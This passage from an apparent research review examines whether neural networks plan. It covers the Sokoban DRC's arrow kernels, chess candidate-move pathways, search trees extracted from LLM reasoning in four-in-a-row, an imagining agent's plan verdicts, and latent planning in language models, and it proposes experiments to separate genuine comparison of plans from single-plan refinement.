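The extension kernel for "right" acts as a limited world model. It extends an arrow from one square to the square where the box would be after the push. The negative values at walls represent the fact that some pushes are impossible. Because the same weights apply at every square, the network can use them on new wall layouts, including those on larger boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore speak of only part of a learned transition model, because a complete model of Sokoban would also give the agent's new position and show that the box now blocks a passage. The kernels move an arrow along the map without producing a new board, so other parts of the network have to supply these consequences. Bush and colleagues argue more broadly that the match between memory and board, together with the ability to represent future pushes and their relevant effects, can serve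 as an implicit world model. On this view, a model only needs to predict what the planner uses. Their example of two boxes competing for one target suggests that the network represents more consequences than the known kernels account for, but it doesn't show how the network does this.

### Is suppression evaluation?

The strength of an arrow resembles an estimate of how good a push is. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and these effects spread back along the route to the current decision. The policy then selects the strongest arrow. This process is broadly similar to value iteration.

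But an arrow's strength does not measure return. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level with two routes to the same target, of lengths 7 and 13. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, leaving the last two squares of each unfinished. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one because that route's final extension was stronger. When they left three squares of the longer route unfinished and two of the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. With a discount factor of 0.97, a bonus of 10 is worth about 8.1 after seven moves and 6.7 after thirteen, so an accurate value estimate would favor the shorter route in both cases.

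The DRC normally takes short routes because they connect sooner. This can still count as search, since breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all routes one step further at a time, also finds the shortest route by reaching the goal along it first, without scoring each route. Taufeeque's 2024 definition is stricter and requires selecting the plan with the highest value. Whether the DRC meets it depends on whether "this route connects and hits no wall" counts as a value. This criterion assesses the predicted result, but only crudely, because it can distinguish a workable route from a blocked one but can't rank two workable routes by length.

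The researchers' position has shifted. The 2025 paper presents the DRC as an example of a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The slides label the inhibition between directions a value function, but conclude only that the researchers can identify "sort of a value function". The cautious wording fits the evidence better. The circuit holds competing partial routes, weakens those that fail, and selects by strength. This is more than repairing a single plan, and it would count as search under a broad definition. But the claim that the network optimizes an objective needs evidence that it prefers the better of two routes that both work.

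### Candidate moves in chess

Researchers can trace how the chess network Leela arrives at several moves in the same position, which provides a different kind of evidence. Lin and colleagues replaced the computations in each layer with approximations made of many simpler units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. For example, one feature might respond to the squares a bishop can reach. For each candidate move, they removed features one by one, kept those whose removal changed the move's probability most, and recorded how these features affected each other. This produced a separate "reasoning pathway" for each move.

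In the missed-checkmate position described earlier, three moves had similar probabilities, and each had its own pathway. The pathway for the mating move included information about the bishop supporting the queen and the defending enemy rook. According to the paper, pathways for different moves run largely in parallel. The network therefore uses different information to assess several moves it could make now, and editing that information changes the moves' probabilities.

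This is still a comparison of moves, not necessarily of plans. Every policy that outputs probabilities compares actions in some sense, even one that has learned only rules of thumb. Lin's group also notes that Leela's final layers score a move from the squares where it starts and ends, which encourages separate pathways. The value-tracking features the group lists respond to the estimated value of the whole position. To show that Leela compares plans, researchers would have to find a predicted continuation for each candidate move and an assessment of where that continuation leads.

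### An experiment that would separate the two

The direct test is to change the predicted worth of one route without changing the route itself, and see whether the choice changes accordingly. This is difficult in the existing DRC because the strength of an arrow seems to represent both whether a box will go in that direction and how promising that direction is. Weakening an arrow to lower the route's predicted worth therefore also erases part of the plan. The experiment with routes of length 7 and 13 has the same problem, since the researchers changed how much of each route was already in place.

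A new training task could separate the two. Filling a target would earn 1, 3 or 5 points depending on its color, the colors would vary from level to level, and there would be time to fill only one target. Each test level would have one box and two equally long routes to different targets.

1. Give the network thinking steps until both routes are present in its state. One leads to a target worth 3 points and the other to a target worth 1.
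2. Find out how the state represents the color of a target, and edit only this. Leave the board and the arrows as they are, and confirm immediately after the edit that both routes can still be decoded.
3. Let the network continue for a few iterations and record which way it pushes the box.

The most informative edit raises the value of the rejected route from 1 to 5 while leaving the preferred route at 3. This should make a network switch routes if it compares them, but not if it only refines a single route, since that route's value hasn't changed. Lowering the value of the preferred route is less informative because a network that refines a single route might also respond by looking for another.

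The experiment needs two controls. First, edits of the same size that don't correspond to any color should have little effect. Otherwise, the network may be reacting to the disturbance itself. The second control tests whether the network has learned to head for the most valuable color without considering how to get there. Researchers would repeat the edit in levels where a wall near the end of the route blocks access to the newly valuable target. If the network still switched, color alone would be attracting it, but if it switched only when the route was open, its choice would depend on both where the route leads and what the outcome is worth.

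The experiment might fail at its first step if the network never keeps a complete second route long enough for researchers to edit its worth. This is a real possibility because the winner-takes-all mechanism starts to remove the weaker direction as soon as both are present. Researchers could temporarily weaken the inhibition, as they did in the level with two equal routes, and restore it after the edit. This would show whether the mechanism can select by worth, but not whether it normally has two complete routes to select from.

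## The same tests on language models that reason in text

When a language model reasons in text, the text shows which options it considered and where it changed course. But the model also computes inside every pass through the network, and that computation may determine the answer regardless of what the model writes. This makes it hard to show that the model's choice depends on a plan, even when the plan is easy to find in the text.

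### Search trees from a board game

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, examined this problem with the game four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4×9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. People have written much less about this game than about chess, so models can rely less on memory. The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models, counting different settings of one model separately, and each pair played four games. Makers of proprietary models release only summaries of the reasoning, so the researchers analyzed only the 14 models with complete traces, 9,696 traces in total.

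To turn a trace into a tree, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5, list every move that the trace considers. Suppose a model writes that if it plays (1,4), the opponent must block at (1,5), and then it can play (2,4). It adds that it could play (0,3) first instead. This tree has a breadth of 2, the number of first moves considered, and a depth of 3, the length of the longest line. To check GPT-5's trees, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5 produced exactly the same tree for 75 percent of them, and the rest were typically off by a single move.

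The 140 hand-made trees contain 800 candidate first moves but only 186 replies by the opponent. Each reply belongs to one candidate, so the models wrote down no reply for at least 614 candidates, or 77 percent.

Models with larger trees won more games, but this could be because better models also write more. The closest comparison to the thinking-step experiments is between GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high reasoning effort. The weights were the same, but at high effort the model wrote larger trees and won more often. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that search improves play. It is good evidence that more reasoning improves play, but longer traces also contain more of everything else, such as descriptions of the board and checks for threats, and some of that may have caused the improvement instead of the larger tree.

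Breadth predicted a model's win rate, and adding depth didn't improve the prediction. This doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from depth, because there were only 14 models and breadth and depth rise together. The models didn't look far ahead. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, compared with four to six for people in earlier research. That comparison is loose, because the figures for people were estimated by fitting a model to their choices, while the figures for language models include only what they wrote.

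### Which parts of the tree affect the choice

The researchers then tried to predict each move from its tree. They scored positions with a function *h* that counts how close each side's pieces are to the center and how many unblocked twos, threes and fours it has in a line. They fitted the weights to each language model's choices. If a candidate move leads to position *s*, its value is

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ min *V*(*s′*)

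where *s′* runs over the positions after the opponent's replies in the tree. One level further down, the player moves again and takes the maximum instead. A position with no continuation in the tree simply gets *h*(*s*). In this formula, γ is the weight of later moves. At γ = 0 the prediction is "myopic" and ignores everything after the first move, and at γ = 1 it uses only the ends of the written lines.

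Suppose move A scores 5 immediately but −10 after the opponent's reply, while move B scores 3 and then 2. The myopic version chooses A, and the full version chooses B. The choice switches from A to B at γ = 1/7, so even a small weight on later moves can change which move is chosen.

The myopic version predicted moves better than the full version for all 13 models with enough data. When only one version predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic one 1,236 times and the full one 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. When the researchers replaced *h* with a more general function, γ was still zero for ten models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. These three values are above the switching point in the example, so later moves may have had some influence in those models.

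Even the myopic version uses some information about the future, because *h* counts any open line of three that a move leaves the opponent, and such a line means the opponent can win next turn. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's lines also won more games. This is expected on the skeptical reading described earlier, since a feature of the present board substitutes for looking ahead.

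The comparison may also be unfair to the full version. A line that ends with the opponent's reply leaves one more opposing piece on the board than a candidate move with no reply, so the moves a model examined will tend to look worse than those it didn't. If models mostly examine the moves they are inclined to play, the full version will wrongly predict that they avoid those moves. The researchers showed that their method can recognize a player who backs up values through these trees, but a language model could use its written lines in some other way.

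They therefore also edited the traces of three models. They cut out certain paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model, and made it choose again without further reasoning. The table shows how often each model's move changed, in percent.

| Text removed | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of another move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
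| The same, but with paragraphs restored that mention only first moves | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| The same, but with paragraphs on the opponent's replies restored too | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

Removing only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1 percent of turns. The choice depends on the text about the chosen move, and the shallow paragraphs are enough to restore that choice almost every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep look-ahead but do not use it to choose their moves.

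The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict, such as "(1,4) looks strong", that the model reached by looking ahead in earlier paragraphs. The deeper lines would then have shaped that verdict, and the model would no longer need them when it chose a move. To test this, researchers could remove the deep paragraphs and let the model rewrite everything that follows. The effect of removing a whole branch is also ambiguous, since a model may be less likely to play a move simply because the trace no longer mentions it.

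Even if the conclusion holds, ignoring deep lines may be sensible. The researchers note that a model may track the board less accurately with each move it imagines, and if so, it does better to rely on the first move. Their results come from one game and mostly from models released in 2025.

### Written alternatives without written evaluations

Outsiders can't inspect the training in which the four-in-a-row models learned to reason. To know where the reasoning came from, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models with 5 million to 1 billion weights from scratch. The models first learned to continue human chess games, then to solve puzzles by writing out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they practiced on puzzles with a reward for playing the whole solution correctly.

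The written reasoning consists only of chess moves. To make training examples, the researchers sampled several continuations from one of their own models, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote out the tree branch by branch, followed by the correct line. The examples show alternatives but include no scores and no explanation of why one line is better than another. If a model trained on them evaluates its alternatives, it has to do so inside the network.

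Larger models solved more puzzles at least once in 16 attempts when they were trained on written continuations than when they were trained on the answers alone, especially when the puzzles were hard. Practice with rewards then increased the share solved on a single attempt, but in the larger models it hardly changed the share solved within 16. This suggests that the practice mostly made the models better at picking solutions they could already find. On easy puzzles, it strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led the models to make correct moves they had almost never made before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

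The models may have become better at picking because they learned to evaluate the lines they write. They might equally have learned stronger preferences for certain moves, with the written lines making little difference. Shen and colleagues' success rates don't distinguish these explanations, but edits like those in the four-in-a-row study could. If researchers replaced the opponent's reply in a written line with a reply that refutes the line, a model that evaluates its lines should choose another move.

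### Judged and actual failure of a first plan

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes an agent called Agima, a single model that handles text and images. After each proposed move, Agima generates a picture of the resulting board and continues from that picture. It also writes evaluations of its plans, which researchers can check by executing the plans in the real game.

Agima first learned from examples. Some followed one plan to the end, and others compared two complete plans whose results a search program had worked out. The single-plan version trained on Sokoban levels with two boxes and then solved 40 percent of levels with four, although it saw the real board only once every five moves. A version trained without pictures solved 2 percent.

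The pictures affect what the agent does. Replacing them with blank images cut success in Sokoban from 40 to 1 percent, and replacing them with correct ones raised success from 37 to 81 percent in a version of Pacman and from 40 to 69 percent in mazes. The blank images could have confused the agent because they were unfamiliar, but confusion can't explain the gains from correct pictures. In Sokoban, correct pictures added only three percentage points, so wrong predictions of the board were not the main cause of failure there.

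The researchers then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on levels with three boxes, rewarding only success and not prescribing how it should reason. Before this training, the agent usually decided from the start to compare two plans. Afterwards, it wrote one plan and added another only if it judged the first a failure. The table covers the episodes in which it wrote a second plan. "Deadlock" levels contain pushes whose harm shows up much later, and "Fork" levels contain choices, some of which lead to dead ends.

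| Test levels | First plan judged a failure, before → after (percent) | First plan failed when executed, before → after (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 31.7 → 100 | 61.0 → 95.5 |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 55.4 → 100 | 81.1 → 97.3 |
| Fork, 3 boxes | 53.5 → 100 | 73.2 → 96.7 |
| Fork, 4 boxes | 57.6 → 100 | 84.8 → 100 |

The 100 percent in the second column shows only that the agent follows the new format, not that its judgment is good, because in that format a second plan appears only after a verdict of failure. The last column is more informative about its judgment. Across the four sets, 120 of the 123 plans that the agent rejected did fail.

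The agent is much worse at noticing that a plan it accepts will fail. It wrote only one plan in 277 of the 400 test episodes and a second plan in the other 123. It solved 41 percent of all episodes and failed in 236. Even if all 123 episodes with a second plan failed, at least 113 of the 277 accepted plans, or 41 percent, also failed. The agent therefore caught at most about half of its failing first plans.

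These figures are still evidence that the verdicts contain information about the plans and are not purely a learned format. If the agent attached the verdict "failure" to plans at random, rejected and accepted plans would fail equally often. But rejected plans failed 98 percent of the time, while accepted plans failed at most 85 percent of the time, assuming that every episode with a second plan succeeded.

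The agent may get this information simply by checking whether all boxes are on targets in its last picture. This would still count as evaluating a plan by its predicted result, though the only possible results would be "solved" and "not solved". It would also explain some of the wrong acceptances, since a wrong picture can show a level as solved when it isn't. A direct test would replace the last picture of an accepted plan with one that shows a stuck box, without changing the moves. If the verdict changed, that would show that it depends on the imagined result.

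The agent satisfies more of the definition of search than the DRC does, because it writes out several plans and rejects some for their predicted outcomes. But it stops at the first plan it judges successful, so it never has to choose between two that work. People also supplied the general form of this procedure, through examples that showed the agent how to write and judge plans. Reward training taught it to make the second plan depend on its verdict on the first.

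### When a second plan is worth writing

Writing more plans doesn't always help. Before reward training, *Train an Imaginative Agent* compared three versions of the agent that had learned from the same levels. One followed a single plan, one also tried out an alternative move at some points, and one compared two complete plans. None saw the real board again after the start. The table gives the percentage of levels solved in each set of 100.

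| Test levels | Single plan | Alternative moves | Two complete plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 2 boxes | 22 | 30 | 60 |
| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 39 | 39 | 48 |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| Fork, 2 boxes | 87 | 84 | 93 |
| Fork, 3 boxes | 34 | 39 | 46 |
| Fork, 4 boxes | 22 | 32 | 22 |

Comparing complete plans helped most on two-box Deadlock levels, where an early mistake shows up late. With four boxes the benefit disappeared, and the small drop on Deadlock levels may be chance. A second plan is useful only if at least one of the two works and the agent can tell which, and both conditions are harder to meet on more difficult levels. Checking single moves had a smaller effect overall but seemed to help more with four boxes, perhaps because it needs only a short prediction.

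Reward training made the agent more selective. The share of episodes with a second plan fell from 76–83 percent to 22–37 percent, depending on the test set. The average number of imagined moves per episode fell from 27.8 to 22.2, while the success rate rose from 30.3 to 41.0 percent. The version that tries out alternative moves improved its success rate from 30.0 to 50.3 percent with slightly fewer imagined moves, and it tried more of its alternatives at positions where a wrong move would make the level unsolvable.

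The improvement may not come from learning when to plan, although it looks that way. The single-plan version also improved a great deal with reward training, so much of the gain probably comes from better first plans. The reward also didn't penalize imagining moves, whereas Labiosa and Hanna penalized their agent for planning. The agent may have dropped many second plans because they rarely changed the outcome, or because the shorter format happened to accompany successful episodes. To test whether it learned when a second plan is worthwhile, researchers could force the agent, after reward training, to write a second plan in every episode or in none, and check whether its own choices lead to more success than either rule.

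### Planning inside a single forward pass

In the four-in-a-row experiment, the three models still chose the same move in 40 to 68 percent of cases after everything they had written about that move was removed. The rest of the trace may have been enough to lead them to it, or they may have worked it out inside the network. A language model can also plan what it will write without writing the plan down.

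*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines this kind of planning by two conditions, both concerning an internal representation of a word or concept that the model has not yet written.

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce the word at a later point, beyond the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write preceding words that prepare for it.

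Their example of meeting only the first condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of Austin may be active as soon as the model reads "Texas", and removing it may prevent the model from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" anyway, so the representation doesn't affect the word in between.

In the simplest task, the model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and choosing "an" over "a" requires anticipating the noun. Of the Qwen-3 models tested, the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". Only the model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it.

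Hanna and Ameisen broke the models' computations into simpler features, much as Lin and colleagues did with the chess network, and found some that represent the coming noun. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where it was correct. Making them five times as strong helped where a model had wrongly chosen "a", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither edit had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default.

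Activating "accountant" might raise "an" directly, because the network stores the two words in similar ways. To test this, the researchers blocked every indirect path from the noun features to the output. The effects became much weaker, so the noun features work partly through other features that select the article. This is planning on a very small scale. A representation of a later action changes the present action, as in the edits to the DRC's arrows, but the model need not compare alternatives or predict anything beyond the noun.

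Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line about a starving rabbit. A representation of "rabbit" was active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

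The Qwen-3 models met only the first condition in this task. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another one. The largest models then ended the line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original and the new line and checked which line made the new rhyme easier to produce. There was almost no difference. The models seem to keep track of the required sound and find a suitable word near the end.

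Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use similar criteria in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, but theirs are easier to automate. To count as planning, a feature must push the output towards a token that the model will write later. Suppressing the feature at an earlier point must change the next token and at least one token in between, and make the later token disappear. If suppression has an effect only immediately before the later token, they call the process improvisation. Unlike Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition, these criteria don't require the words in between to suit the planned one.

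By these criteria, Gemma-2-2B, which is much smaller than the largest Qwen-3 model, improvised when given the same couplet. It ended its line with "habit", but the features for that word mattered only when the model was about to produce it. On 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves, Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. They could not classify the other 36 as either.

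| Model | Task | Later word represented and causing the output | Preceding words affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Couplet | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3, 14 billion weights | "A" or "an" | Yes | Yes, by one word |
| Qwen-3, 4 and 8 billion | "A" or "an" | In part | In part |
| Qwen-3, 8 and 14 billion | Couplets | Often | Little sign that they prepare for the rhyme |
| Gemma-2-2B | Couplet | Only immediately before the word | No |
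| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | Code | In 13 of 60 tasks | They change in the same 13 |

The base version of Gemma, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It sometimes planned for the wrong token. In one task, the program had to compute tetrahedral numbers, whose formula contains the factor (*n* + 2). The base model had features for the "2" but also for a minus sign, so it wrote a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

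The same task shows how the criteria can misidentify planning. In the instruction-tuned model, the earliest feature that counted as planning for the "2" was active in the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions, which seem to be for a function that finds the *n*-th tetrahedral number. A language model reads from left to right, so at "find" it has not yet read what to find, and nothing at that position can be a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature may have changed the program for a more general reason, such as making the model worse at handling all numbers. Features at later positions could still represent a plan. Researchers could check by suppressing the same features in tasks whose solutions contain no "2". If those programs also failed, the features would be needed for writing code in general rather than for this particular plan.
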